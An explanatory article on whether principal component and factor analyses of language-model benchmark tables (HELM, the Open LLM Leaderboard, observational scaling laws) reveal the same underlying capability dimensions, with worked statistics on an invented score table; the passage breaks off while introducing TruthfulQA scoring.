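# Do different benchmark suites reveal the same underlying capabilities in language models?

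## The question and the statistics it needs

Researchers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as school maths problems or questions about a passage of text, with a rule that gives each model a score. A suite is a collection of benchmarks that a team runs on many models under the same protocol. Two well-known suites are HELM, from Stanford University, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, from the company Hugging Face. A suite produces a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark.

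Such tables have many overlapping columns, so several teams have used two old statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis, to reduce them to a few underlying dimensions. Suppose two teams do this with different models and different benchmarks, and each finds three dimensions. If both teams have found the same three, the dimensions are probably facts about language models. Otherwise, the dimensions may depend more on the choice of benchmarks or models, and a label like "reasoning" may mean different things in different tables.

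The methods come from research on human intelligence. In 1904 Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolchildren on classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two tones apart. Every pair of these correlated positively, from 0.40 to 0.83, and Spearman attributed this to one function common to all of them plus something specific to each. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, allowed more than one common factor, with the number depending on the data. Recent work replaces the test-takers with language models and the tests with benchmarks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, present this as extending the study of individual differences to a new population, while Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, call the analogy mathematical rather than cognitive. The algebra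 doesn't require models to think like people. Unlike people, however, language models have design parameters, such as size, that strongly affect most scores, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that a supposed capability can turn out to be a proxy for size.

### A small score table

Here is an invented score table with six models and four benchmarks, all scored out of 100.

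| Model | Arithmetic | Algebra | Reading | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9 | 54 | 46 |
| B | 38 | 51 | 39 | 47 |
| C | 58 | 41 | 46 | 61 |
| D | 54 | 37 | 64 | 79 |
| E | 45 | 57 | 78 | 86 |
| F | 85 | 75 | 79 | 71 |

A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. Arithmetic and Algebra correlate at about 0.8, and so do Reading and Summaries. Each maths benchmark correlates with each language benchmark at about 0.5. All six correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

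PCA first puts the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each benchmark then has a variance of 1, so the table has a total variance of 4. The first component is the weighted sum of the four columns that varies most from model to model, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. Here every benchmark gets a weight of 0.5, so the component is a kind of overall average. Its variance is 2.8, or 70% of the total. This percentage is the share of variance explained that papers report.

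The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. It has weights of 0.5 on the maths benchmarks and -0.5 on the language benchmarks, and accounts for another 20% of the variance. Model F scores highest on the first component. On the second, B scores about 1.1 and E about -1.1, so B is better at maths, and E better at language, than you would expect from their overall levels. The last two components together account for the remaining 10%, and most analysts would drop them.

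PCA does not assume that anything caused the scores. *Factor Models* (Shalizi, 2016) describes it as a purely algebraic way of summarizing rows of numbers with fewer numbers.

### The factor model

Factor analysis starts from a guess about where the scores came from. It treats the factors as unobserved variables that cause whatever the benchmarks share, and it leaves each benchmark some variance of its own. With two factors, a model's standardized score on one benchmark is

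score = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + benchmark-specific error

Kearns writes the same thing for all benchmarks at once as **x = Lf + e**. **x** holds one model's scores, and **L** is the table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor. A loading measures how strongly a benchmark depends on a factor. **f** holds the model's factor scores, which are its positions on the factors, and **e** holds the errors. Under the usual assumptions, the factors are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, and the errors are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another.

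That last assumption does most of the work. If errors never correlate, two benchmarks can correlate only through the factors, so their correlation must equal the product of their loadings on factor 1 plus the product of their loadings on factor 2. The invented table fits this with loadings of 0.81 on factor 1 for all four benchmarks, and on factor 2 of 0.39 for maths and -0.39 for language. The squares of those numbers are about 0.65 and 0.15. For Arithmetic and Algebra the sum is 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.80, and for Arithmetic and Reading it is 0.65 - 0.15 = 0.50, as required. (Four benchmarks are really too few to pin down two factors, and other loadings would fit too. A serious analysis needs more benchmarks per factor.)

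The same squares also divide each benchmark's variance into two parts. The factors account for 0.80 of it, which is called its communality, and the remaining 0.20 is its uniqueness.

Thurstone divided the 0.20 labeled "error" into chance error and a specific part, which reflects a real ability that only one test in the set requires. In an analysis of sixty adjectives for describing people, Thurstone found that "talented" had an unusually large specific part, and guessed that this was because few other adjectives on the list concerned intellect. Benchmark suites will have the same problem. If a suite contains a single coding benchmark, coding skill may be counted as error; with three more coding benchmarks, it could show up as a factor. Two suites could therefore yield different factors even if their results for the models don't conflict.

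PCA has no separate error term. Kearns shows that setting **e** to zero in the factor model gives the PCA decomposition, so if PCA is read as a theory of common causes, it treats all variance as shared. In the invented table, two components account for 90% of the variance, while two factors account for 80%. The extra ten percentage points are benchmark-specific variance that the components include. As a result, the two components imply a correlation of 0.9 between Arithmetic and Algebra, but the actual correlation is 0.8.

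In real benchmarks, the specific part might come from an odd answer format or a badly phrased prompt. Kearns argues that factor analysis separates such quirks from the estimates of capability, while PCA mixes them in. Maimon and colleagues add that one idiosyncratic benchmark with a large variance can dominate a component. Osborne (2015), in *What is Rotating in Exploratory Factor Analysis?*, criticizes PCA more harshly, treating it as a shortcut left over from the days of hand calculation.

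That criticism seems too harsh for score tables. PCA requires no assumptions about causes, and its component scores are calculated exactly from the data, whereas factor scores are estimates. The two methods also give similar loadings when communalities are high. Here, the first component correlates at 0.84 with each benchmark, and the factor loading is 0.81. But the shares of variance from the two methods are not comparable, so anyone comparing two published analyses should check which method each one used.

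Finding a general factor, one on which all or nearly all benchmarks load positively, often adds no evidence beyond the positive correlations themselves. *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015), a set of notes by Shalizi, explains why. If every correlation in the table is positive, a theorem of linear algebra (the Frobenius-Perron theorem) guarantees that the analyst can choose factors so that the one with the largest share of variance has only positive loadings. So if a second suite also has a positive manifold, meaning that all its correlations are positive, a general factor in that suite is no further evidence of anything, though the manifold itself may be interesting.

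### Rotation

We can plot two of the benchmarks, Algebra and Reading, with factor 1 on the horizontal axis and factor 2 on the vertical axis. Algebra is at (0.81, 0.39) and Reading is at (0.81, -0.39). If we draw an arrow from the origin to each point, the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them, about 51 degrees, are enough to reproduce both communalities and the correlation of 0.5.

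Turning the axes by 45 degrees while leaving the arrows in place changes Algebra's coordinates to (0.84, 0.30) and Reading's to (0.30, 0.84). The correlation is still 0.84 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.84, or 0.50. The scores in the table fit both sets of axes equally well, so an analyst could report either a general ability and a second factor that contrasts maths with language (the original axes) or a maths ability and a language ability (the turned axes).

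| | Original axes | Axes turned 45° | Axes along the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra: loadings on factors 1 and 2 | 0.81, 0.39 | 0.84, 0.30 | 0.89, 0 |
| Reading: loadings on factors 1 and 2 | 0.81, -0.39 | 0.30, 0.84 | 0, 0.89 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

The last column shows an oblique rotation, which allows the factors to correlate by letting their axes meet at angles other than 90 degrees. Each benchmark then loads on only one factor, and the correlation between the factors captures the overlap between maths and language. Osborne recommends oblique rotation as a default, arguing that abilities and attitudes usually correlate and that little is lost if they don't.

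Osborne's example shows how much rotation can change a reader's impression. It uses fourteen questionnaire items, eight about solving engineering problems and six about interest in engineering. Before rotation, all fourteen load at 0.63 or more on the first factor, so they appear to measure a single trait. After an oblique rotation, the problem-solving items load on one factor and the interest items on another, and each item barely loads on the other group's factor.

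Rotation also changes how the variance divides between factors. Across the four invented benchmarks, factor 1 explains 65% of the variance and factor 2 explains 15% on the original axes. After a 45-degree rotation, each explains 40%, and the total is still 80%. A claim that "the first factor explains 65% of the variance" therefore depends partly on the choice of axes.

Thurstone recognized in 1934 that the data can determine how many factors an analyst needs without determining what they are. He compared this to describing a particle's motion, which a physicist can do with one arrow or with separate arrows along the x, y and z axes, whichever is convenient. *Factor Models in Statistics* makes the same point for the general case and adds that a reason to prefer one set of axes has to come from knowledge outside the scores.

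PCA avoids the ambiguity by requiring each component to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. But the result depends on the mix of benchmarks. If eight more maths benchmarks were added to the invented table, the first component would give more weight to maths, even though the six models hadn't changed.

The two teams' loadings can therefore look quite different while describing the same space, and two of their factors may share a label only because the teams tend to rotate in the same way. A fair comparison requires aligning the two solutions first, then applying a measure such as the congruence coefficient, which measures how similar two columns of loadings are.

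### Four levels of replication

Whether dimensions replicate across benchmark suites depends on what has to match. Psychologists already have weaker and stricter standards for this. In *Replication Analysis in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Osborne and Fitzpatrick (2012) require at least the same number of factors with the same items on each. Their stricter standard also requires loadings of similar size, and they suggest worrying about an item once its loadings in the two samples differ by 0.20. Their setting is easier than this one because both samples answer the same questionnaire. Two benchmark suites may have few benchmarks in common, and people also want to use the dimensions to rank models and forecast scores, so it helps to distinguish four levels of replication.

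| Level | What has to agree | What the comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Number | Both suites need the same number of dimensions | Two score tables |
| 2. Loadings | Benchmarks of the same kind load on the same dimensions, about as strongly, once the axes are in line | Shared benchmarks, or an agreed way to match them by kind |
| 3. Ordering | Each dimension puts the models in the same order | Models that both suites tested |
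| 4. Prediction | The dimensions from either suite predict scores on a new benchmark equally well | A benchmark that belongs to neither suite |

Earlier work has also used prediction. Kearns compares competing methods by how well their capability estimates predict scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting. Observational scaling, which forecasts new scores from a few components, depends on the same kind of prediction.

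Two analyses can find the same number of components but different loadings. Suppose the first team has only the Arithmetic and Algebra columns of the invented table, and the second has only Reading and Summaries. Each team runs PCA and finds one component that accounts for 90% of the variance. Yet the first team has measured maths and the second has measured language. Their components correlate at only about 0.56 across the six models, and one team ranks model F first while the other ranks E first. Using two columns per team is an extreme case, but the same problem could arise if one team used ten maths benchmarks and the other used ten reading benchmarks.

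Thurstone raised this objection to Spearman's general factor, known as *g*. He wrote that it is easy to put together several batteries of tests that each need only one common factor. But if a few tests from each battery are combined, one factor no longer suffices, and it is unclear which of the original factors was *g*. Thurstone reanalysed twenty tests that another psychologist, William Brown, had used to support a single general intelligence, and found two clusters, one verbal and one perceptual. Brown had identified the perceptual cluster with *g* and attributed the rest to verbal ability. Thurstone thought it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and treat perception as the special case.

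Two suites can also agree at one of the other levels but not at another. Rotating the factors does not change a linear forecast that uses all of them, so two suites can predict a new benchmark equally well even when their named factors look nothing alike. Under a strong positive manifold, almost any average of benchmarks will put the models in roughly the same order, so agreement on the first dimension is weak evidence that two suites measure the same capabilities. In the invented table, most suites would place F near the top and A near the bottom. It would be stronger evidence if a second suite, with other benchmarks, also found that B leans towards maths and E towards language.

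## Three analyses that found a few dimensions

In 2023 and 2024, three research teams looked for such dimensions in real benchmark scores. One used HELM, another used the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the third combined scores from several leaderboards with its own tests. The results describe models from 2024 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced.

### Three factors in HELM

Burnell and colleagues kept 27 of HELM's 34 benchmarks. They dropped benchmarks with many missing scores, some with no clear cognitive content (such as filling gaps in a database), and one of two near-identical versions of a question-answering benchmark. Their sample had 29 models, released between 2020 and January 2023, with 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Seventeen of the models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

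The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.56. A few pairs correlated negatively, the lowest at -0.25, but the correlations came close to a positive manifold.

The team chose three factors using the Hull method, which stops adding factors when one more would improve the fit too little. They then estimated the loadings with an oblique rotation. A rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated gave very similar results. Here are the loadings for eleven of the 27 benchmarks.

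| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Summarize BBC articles | 0.91 | 0.05 | -0.09 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation of a scene | 0.88 | 0.21 | -0.04 |
| NarrativeQA | Answer questions about a book or film script | 0.86 | 0.25 | -0.05 |
| TwitterAAE | Predict the next piece of text in tweets | -0.09 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
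| The Pile | Predict the next piece of text in many kinds of writing | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| BLiMP | Tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | 0.03 | 0.80 | -0.09 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| BBQ | Answer questions that test for social bias | -0.02 | -0.06 | 1.01 |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite common false beliefs | -0.15 | -0.06 | 1.03 |
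| MMLU | Take a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | 0.45 | -0.13 | 0.64 |
| bAbI | Draw conclusions from very short stories | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

(Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.)

The factor names are the team's interpretation. The first author, a cognitive scientist, had labeled each benchmark with the main ability it seemed to require, and the team compared those labels with the loadings. Language modelling is the clearest case, since only four benchmarks load strongly on it and all four test prediction or grammar directly. Reasoning is less clear because it includes the maths benchmarks but also BBQ, TruthfulQA and a benchmark on spotting toxic comments, while bAbI, which tests deduction, is split across all three factors. Burnell and colleagues suggest that BBQ and TruthfulQA require a model to work out an answer instead of relying on stored knowledge.

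The factor scores suggest another explanation. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, score 3.11 and 3.58 on reasoning, where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. The next-highest model scores 1.04, and most of the others are slightly below zero. Squaring and summing the published scores shows that these two closely related models account for about 78% of the variance in reasoning. Almost anything they did unusually well would therefore load on this factor, whether or not it required reasoning.

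The three factors together account for 82% of the variance: 33% for comprehension, 31% for reasoning and 17% for language modelling. (The paper lists these shares without naming the factors, and elsewhere numbers language modelling second. But the loadings and factor correlations reproduce the three shares only if the 31% belongs to reasoning.)

That sounds like a good summary of the table, yet the factor model fits poorly. To measure fit, analysts compare the observed correlations with those that the loadings imply. The mismatch gives a statistic called chi-squared (χ²). If the factor model is right, χ² should be close to the degrees of freedom (df), which is roughly the number of correlations minus the number of loadings the analyst can adjust. Two common indices use this comparison:

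RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of language models, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline in which no two benchmarks correlate. RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is 0 for a perfect fit and rises as the fit worsens. CFI, the comparative fit index, is the share of the baseline's misfit that the factors remove, so 1 is a perfect fit.

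Burnell and colleagues report an RMSEA of 0.26 and a CFI of 0.70. Kearns cites conventions under which an acceptable model has an RMSEA of at most 0.10 and a CFI of at least 0.90. A model can explain most of the variance and still miss these thresholds, because RMSEA and CFI depend on the correlations that the factors leave unexplained. If two benchmarks' scores still correlate after accounting for the factors, the factor model's central assumption is wrong for that pair.

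The team attributed the misfit to the small sample. That is probably partly right, since χ² tends to be too high when there are barely more models than benchmarks, as here. But with 29 models, it is hard to tell how much of the misfit comes from sample size and how much from a wrong factor model.

As a check, the team ran a Bayesian factor analysis, which works better with small samples. The version they used estimates the number of factors and assigns each benchmark to at most one. It also found three factors, and it assigned every benchmark except one based on the American law school admission test. Of the 26 it assigned, 25 went to the factor on which they had the highest loading in the first analysis. The three factors are therefore unlikely to be a result of the choice of estimation method. However, both analyses used the same 29 models and 27 benchmarks, so the second can't show that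 the factors would appear with other models or benchmarks.

Burnell and colleagues then compared the factor scores with model size (the logarithm of the number of parameters), instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) and the amount of text used in training. The amount of text showed no clear relationship with any factor, perhaps because it varied little across the sample. The table gives the correlations for size and instruction tuning, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

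| Factor | Correlation with size | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 (0.46 to 0.85) | 0.23 (-0.13 to 0.54) |
| Language modelling | 0.49 (0.16 to 0.72) | -0.50 (-0.72 to -0.17) |
| Reasoning | 0.51 (0.19 to 0.73) | 0.44 (0.11 to 0.69) |

They conclude that size matters more for comprehension than for the other two, but the intervals overlap so much that this is only suggestive. Instruction-tuned models tend to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, and a single general ability could not produce correlations with opposite signs. A plausible reason for the difference is that instruction tuning moves a model away from its original training objective of predicting text.

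Even so, only eight of the 29 models were instruction-tuned, and their scores varied a lot. The smallest InstructGPT model scores -4.00 on language modelling, by far the lowest in the sample, while the two davinci versions are above average. The team suggests that the small models may have been too small to tune without damage. If so, the negative correlation may reflect the effect of tuning small models more than the effect of tuning in general.

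The comprehension factor correlates at 0.51 with the reasoning factor and at 0.43 with the language modelling factor. The reasoning and language modelling factors correlate at 0.22, and the interval for that estimate includes zero.

Burnell and colleagues asked for a replication with more models, and warned that naming factors is partly subjective and that other benchmarks could change the structure. HELM's designers had built many of the benchmarks around a format, such as question answering, rather than a particular ability. HELM had no benchmark for creative writing, for example, so the analysis could not have found a creative factor.

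### A general factor in the Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard listed many more models, because anyone could submit one. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analyzed all 1,232 models listed at the time. Ilić started with 60 sets of questions, 57 of them MMLU subjects. Random guessing gets about 25% on most of these sets, so Ilić dropped every set on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%. A little over twenty sets remained.

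One factor accounted for 85% of the variance in what remained. Most loadings were above 0.9, with a few exceptions, such as college mathematics at 0.74 and TruthfulQA at 0.57. The college mathematics figure is hard to interpret because the average model scored only 31% on those questions. When scores are that close to guessing, much of the variation is noise, which lowers the loading.

Ilić ran the same analysis on GLUE, an older suite of language-understanding benchmarks, with 88 models and ten benchmarks. Again, one factor accounted for 85% of the variance.

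To test whether the general factor depends on the choice of questions, Ilić also drew two separate groups of ten question sets at random from the leaderboard, extracted a general factor from each, and correlated the models' scores on the two factors. The average correlation over 100 repetitions was 0.99. However, both groups always covered the same models, and almost all the question sets came from MMLU. The result shows that question sets drawn mostly from one benchmark rank models consistently, but it doesn't show that independent suites do.

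Another problem is that many entries on the leaderboard were slight variations of one another. A user could adjust a popular open model a little and submit it under a new name. If hundreds of entries are near-copies of a strong model and hundreds more are near-copies of a weak one, every benchmark will separate the two groups, and the correlations between benchmarks will rise.

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tried to fix this the following year. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models on March 8, 2024. They used a clustering algorithm to find groups of almost identical entries and thinned these out, leaving 2,680 models. They then removed one duplicate and the models that had since disappeared from the site, leaving 2,415. Finally, they treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and twenty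 or fewer single-character edits could turn one name into the other. This left 591 models.

Names are a crude guide to ancestry. Adjusted copies of the same model can have completely different names, and unrelated models with short names can be within twenty edits of each other. The results were very similar in the sample of 2,415 and in a third sample of 1,599, which the researchers selected by judging names and sizes themselves. That is reassuring, but all three samples come from the same leaderboard, and none excludes every relative of a popular model.

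Unlike Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac began with a theory. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, a general ability sits above a set of broad abilities, which in turn affect performance on particular tests. The researchers chose twelve benchmark scores, nine of them made from parts of MMLU, and assigned three to each of four broad abilities:

- Fluid reasoning, or solving unfamiliar problems: HellaSwag, GSM8K and some elementary maths questions from MMLU.
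- Quantitative knowledge: three sets of maths questions from MMLU.
- Reading and writing: two MMLU history exams with long passages, and Winogrande, in which a model has to work out what an ambiguous sentence refers to.
- Domain-specific knowledge: three groups of MMLU subjects, covering law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts.

The researchers tried confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst decides in advance which benchmarks may load on which factors. In the hypothesized model, general ability explains part of the variance in each of four broad abilities, and the rest is specific to that ability. The estimate of this specific variance was negative for two of the four abilities. Variance cannot be negative, so the researchers rejected the solution.

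The published correlations show why the human categories were a bad match. HellaSwag correlates at 0.95 with Winogrande, which the researchers had placed under reading, but at only 0.58 and 0.45 with the other two measures of fluid reasoning. Two sets of MMLU elementary mathematics questions ended up under different abilities, and they correlate at 0.35, the lowest figure in the table.

A simpler pattern appears if we put the five maths scores in one group and the other seven in another, then average the correlations.

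| | Five maths scores | Seven other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Five maths scores | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Seven other scores | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The maths scores correlate no more strongly with one another than with the other seven scores, so there is little sign of a separate maths ability. However, most of the maths tests were short and therefore noisy, which could hide one. The other seven scores do form a cluster.

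That is close to what Ilić and Gignac ended up with. After one-factor and two-factor models also fitted badly, they tried a bifactor model, in which every benchmark loads on a general factor and some also load on a second factor. The second factor covered reading and domain-specific knowledge. They also allowed the errors of three pairs of scores to correlate, including HellaSwag with Winogrande and the two history exams with each other.

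The bifactor model had a CFI of 0.984. Its χ² was 250.42 with 44 degrees of freedom, which for 591 models gives an RMSEA of √[206.42 / (44 × 590)], or 0.089. This is slightly worse than the limit of 0.08 the researchers had set, but they accepted it because another index, based on the average size of the leftover correlations, was very good.

Loadings on the general factor averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, with the highest for a set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics. The squared loadings add up to 7.87, and dividing by the twelve benchmarks shows that the general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance. The average loading on the second factor was 0.50.

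The 65.6% is evidence of a strong general factor, but the figure depends on the method. The 66 correlations average 0.73, so a plain average of the twelve standardized scores would capture 75% of the total variance. The first component in PCA captures at least as much variance as any other weighted sum, so PCA on the same table would give 75% or more.

The fit also came partly from adjusting the model to the data. The researchers added the second factor after looking at exploratory results, and added the third pair of correlated errors because their software indicated that it would improve the fit. Both changes are reasonable, but the model then needs testing on new data. In a replication on a suite with several benchmarks like HellaSwag and Winogrande, the overlap captured by the correlated errors might appear as a separate factor.

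Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54 across 577 models. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. Scores levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, then rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. The second factor rose with size among small models and then stopped. Its linear correlation with size was only 0.11, which understates the relationship because it is curved, and its rank correlation was 0.42.

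Ilić and Gignac called their general factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". They thought the benchmarks might measure achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training data, more than the ability to handle new problems. Their twelve scores were all verbal or mathematical, with no tests of memory, speed or spatial ability, and they noted that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor. In people, tests of mental ability usually correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50. The higher correlations for language models may be partly due to longer and more reliable tests, since a person would get tired answering 10,000 HellaSwag questions.

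### Components in place of training compute

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) had a more practical aim. They used PCA as a step towards forecasting how well models would do on difficult tasks.

Researchers usually make such forecasts with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Within one family of models, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the relation is often close to a straight line on logarithmic axes:

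log(error) ≈ β × log(compute) + α

But β and α differ between families, and most families have only three to five models. Compute isn't comparable across families either. The largest BLOOM model took about 4.6 times as much compute to train as the smallest Llama 2 model, yet it scored 31% on MMLU, compared with 44% for the Llama model. For commercial models such as GPT-4, developers often don't publish the compute.

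Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute they could calculate from benchmark scores. They collected 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. The eight benchmarks were MMLU, HellaSwag, Winogrande, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (school science questions), HumanEval (programming), and XWinograd (a multilingual benchmark similar to Winogrande). They applied PCA without rescaling the scores, so benchmarks whose scores varied more had more influence on the result.

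The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. The researchers interpreted the first as general capability, because it is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. They called the second "reasoning", because it emphasizes maths and coding, and the third "programming".

The first three components would account for at least three eighths of the variance in any table with eight benchmarks, even if none of the benchmarks were correlated. The 97% is far above that minimum. The labels for the smaller components are less certain. HumanEval is the only benchmark in which models write programs, and GSM8K is the only one devoted to maths. Because PCA has no separate error term, the "programming" component could reflect quirks of HumanEval as well as programming skill.

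The models did still differ in programming ability, partly because the sample included four families built for writing code. StarCoderBase, the largest model in one of these families, solved 34% of the HumanEval problems and scored 47% on HellaSwag. OPT-66B, a general model from Meta, solved 1% of HumanEval and scored 76% on HellaSwag. No single ranking can describe both models well. With fewer coding models in the sample, PCA would probably have found a smaller programming component.

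The researchers then used three equations to connect the components to compute and to new tasks. **S** stands for a model's scores on the three components.

1. Benchmark scores ≈ **γS**. Each score on the eight benchmarks is approximately a weighted sum of the three components, and PCA supplies the weights **γ**.
2. **S** ≈ **θ** × log(compute) + **ν**. Within a family, each component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The slopes **θ** and starting points **ν** belong to the family, so they capture how efficiently it turns compute into capability.
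3. logit(error on a new task) ≈ **β** · **S** + α. The logit function stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so the predicted error follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. The coefficients **β** and α are the same for every family.

The third equation does not contain compute. If it holds, a researcher can fit one curve to models from all 21 families, because **S** already reflects any difference in efficiency between families. The researcher can also place a commercial model on the curve without knowing how much compute its developer used. Ruan and colleagues call the method observational because it uses existing models instead of training new ones. They applied it to tasks outside the original eight benchmarks, such as tests of models acting as agents.

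For the second equation, they estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For example, the smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²² operations. Within each family they plotted, a straight line in log compute explained more than 90% of the variance in the first component. The relation generally held for the second and third components too, but was weaker.

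That figure is easier to reach than it sounds, because some families had only three or four models, and a line usually fits three rising points well. Larger families, such as Pythia and OPT with eight models each, provide better evidence.

The components can also be converted back into units of compute. For a given task, the third equation reduces a model's three component scores to one number, P = **β** · **S** + α. For the Llama 2 models, P is approximately w × log(compute) + b, where w and b come from fitting a line to that family. Solving for compute gives

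log(Llama-2-equivalent compute) = (P − b) / w

This is the amount of compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. As an invented example, suppose that w is 2, with base-10 logarithms, and b is -45. A model from another family with P = 1 then has a Llama-2-equivalent compute of 10²³ operations, even if its developer used ten times as much. All the models can therefore be plotted on one horizontal axis.

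This conversion could have worked even if the components weren't separate abilities, because they only need to carry the information that compute carries, adjusted for efficiency. Kearns argues that the leading component is largely a proxy for size. Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that their equations treat all models in a family as equally efficient and don't account for contamination, in which benchmark questions leak into the training data and raise a model's score without making it more capable.

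They also repeated the PCA on instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and found a similar pattern, with three components accounting for 98.6% of the variance. This second table had 27 models and all eight original benchmarks except XWinograd. Several of the models, such as Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, were tuned versions of base models in the first table. Most scores for the commercial models came from the developers' own reports, which may have used different testing methods. The result suggests that a few components still account for most of the variance after instruction tuning, but because both tables used nearly the same benchmarks, it doesn't show what a different suite would give.

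## Choosing the suites and preparing the score tables

Before extracting any dimensions, an analyst has to choose the suites, decide which scores count as the same benchmark, and turn the results into a table of numbers. Some of these choices can make different suites look alike, and others can hide real agreement.

### Overlap between the published analyses

Two analyses of the same scores will tend to find the same dimensions, even if other suites would show different ones. This is a problem for two of the three analyses, which both relied on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac downloaded their scores from it in March 2024. Two months later, Ruan and colleagues used it as the main source for six of their eight benchmarks. They took their HumanEval scores mainly from another leaderboard, EvalPlus, and ran XWinograd themselves.

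| Benchmark | HELM table (29 models) | Leaderboard table (591 models) | Ruan table (77 base models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 column | 9 columns | 1 column |
| HellaSwag | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GSM8K | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Winogrande | No | Yes | Yes |
| ARC-Challenge, HumanEval, XWinograd | No | No | Yes |
| 23 others | Yes | No | No |

All twelve of Ilić and Gignac's scores come from benchmarks that are also in the Ruan table, and the two samples probably share many models. The strong general dimension in both is therefore closer to a single result than to two independent ones.

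HELM is a better comparison because a different team ran the tests and 23 of the 27 benchmarks are in neither of the other tables. But only four models, BLOOM, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and OPT-66B, are in both Burnell and colleagues' sample and Ruan's base-model sample. That is too few to test whether two suites rank models in the same order, since two random rankings of four models match exactly one time in 24. The four models also have very similar scores. Their HELM factor scores range only from 0.88 to 1.22 on language modelling and from -0.51 to -0.01 on reasoning. In the Ruan table, they score between 25% and 31% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%.

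Later data would allow a better test. Ten open models in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a smaller version of HELM, are also in Ruan's base-model sample, judging by their names. They range from Yi-6B to Llama 2 70B. Another option is to compare the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard with the second, which replaced all six benchmarks. The best design is to choose the models first and run both suites on all of them.

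Benchmarks that appear in both suites help an analyst match the two sets of loadings, but they also put the same questions and flaws in both tables, so it makes sense to run the comparison with and without them.

### One name, several measurements

Scores for the same benchmark may not be measured the same way. For *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face's leaderboard team ran three versions of the MMLU test code on the same models: the original, HELM's, and the one in the EleutherAI harness, the open-source testing software behind the leaderboard. The scores and model rankings differed a lot, as Analytics India Magazine reported. LLaMA-65B scored 0.488 with the harness, against a published score of 0.637. The Ruan table, compiled mainly from the leaderboard in May 2024, lists 0.639 for the same model, so the download date can also matter.

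A change of software can distort the correlations if it moves some models' scores more than others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, assembled public scores for 84 recent models and warn that a different harness can move a score by more than five points. Repeated runs with identical prompts can also differ by one to three points. Developers add to the problem by reporting scores from non-standard prompts, a practice criticized in Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024).

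Some errors are large enough to spot by eye. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) includes a table of scores from the second version of the leaderboard, in which Qwen2-72B-Instruct scores 0.38 on the hardest maths questions and its successor, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores 0.01. The newer model probably gave its answers in a format that the software couldn't read. With a few such entries in the table, a dimension labelled "maths" could mostly reflect differences in formatting.

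### TruthfulQA in two suites

In HELM, scores on TruthfulQA and GSM8K correlate at 0.92, so models that are good at school maths also tend to do well on TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions. In the Ruan table, TruthfulQA scores fall as the Pythia models get larger, from 0.475 at 70 million parameters to 0.330 at 12 billion. The two results could differ because of how TruthfulQA was scored or which models were tested.

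There are several ways to score the benchmark. *TruthFlow* (2025) defines the two standard multiple-choice scores:

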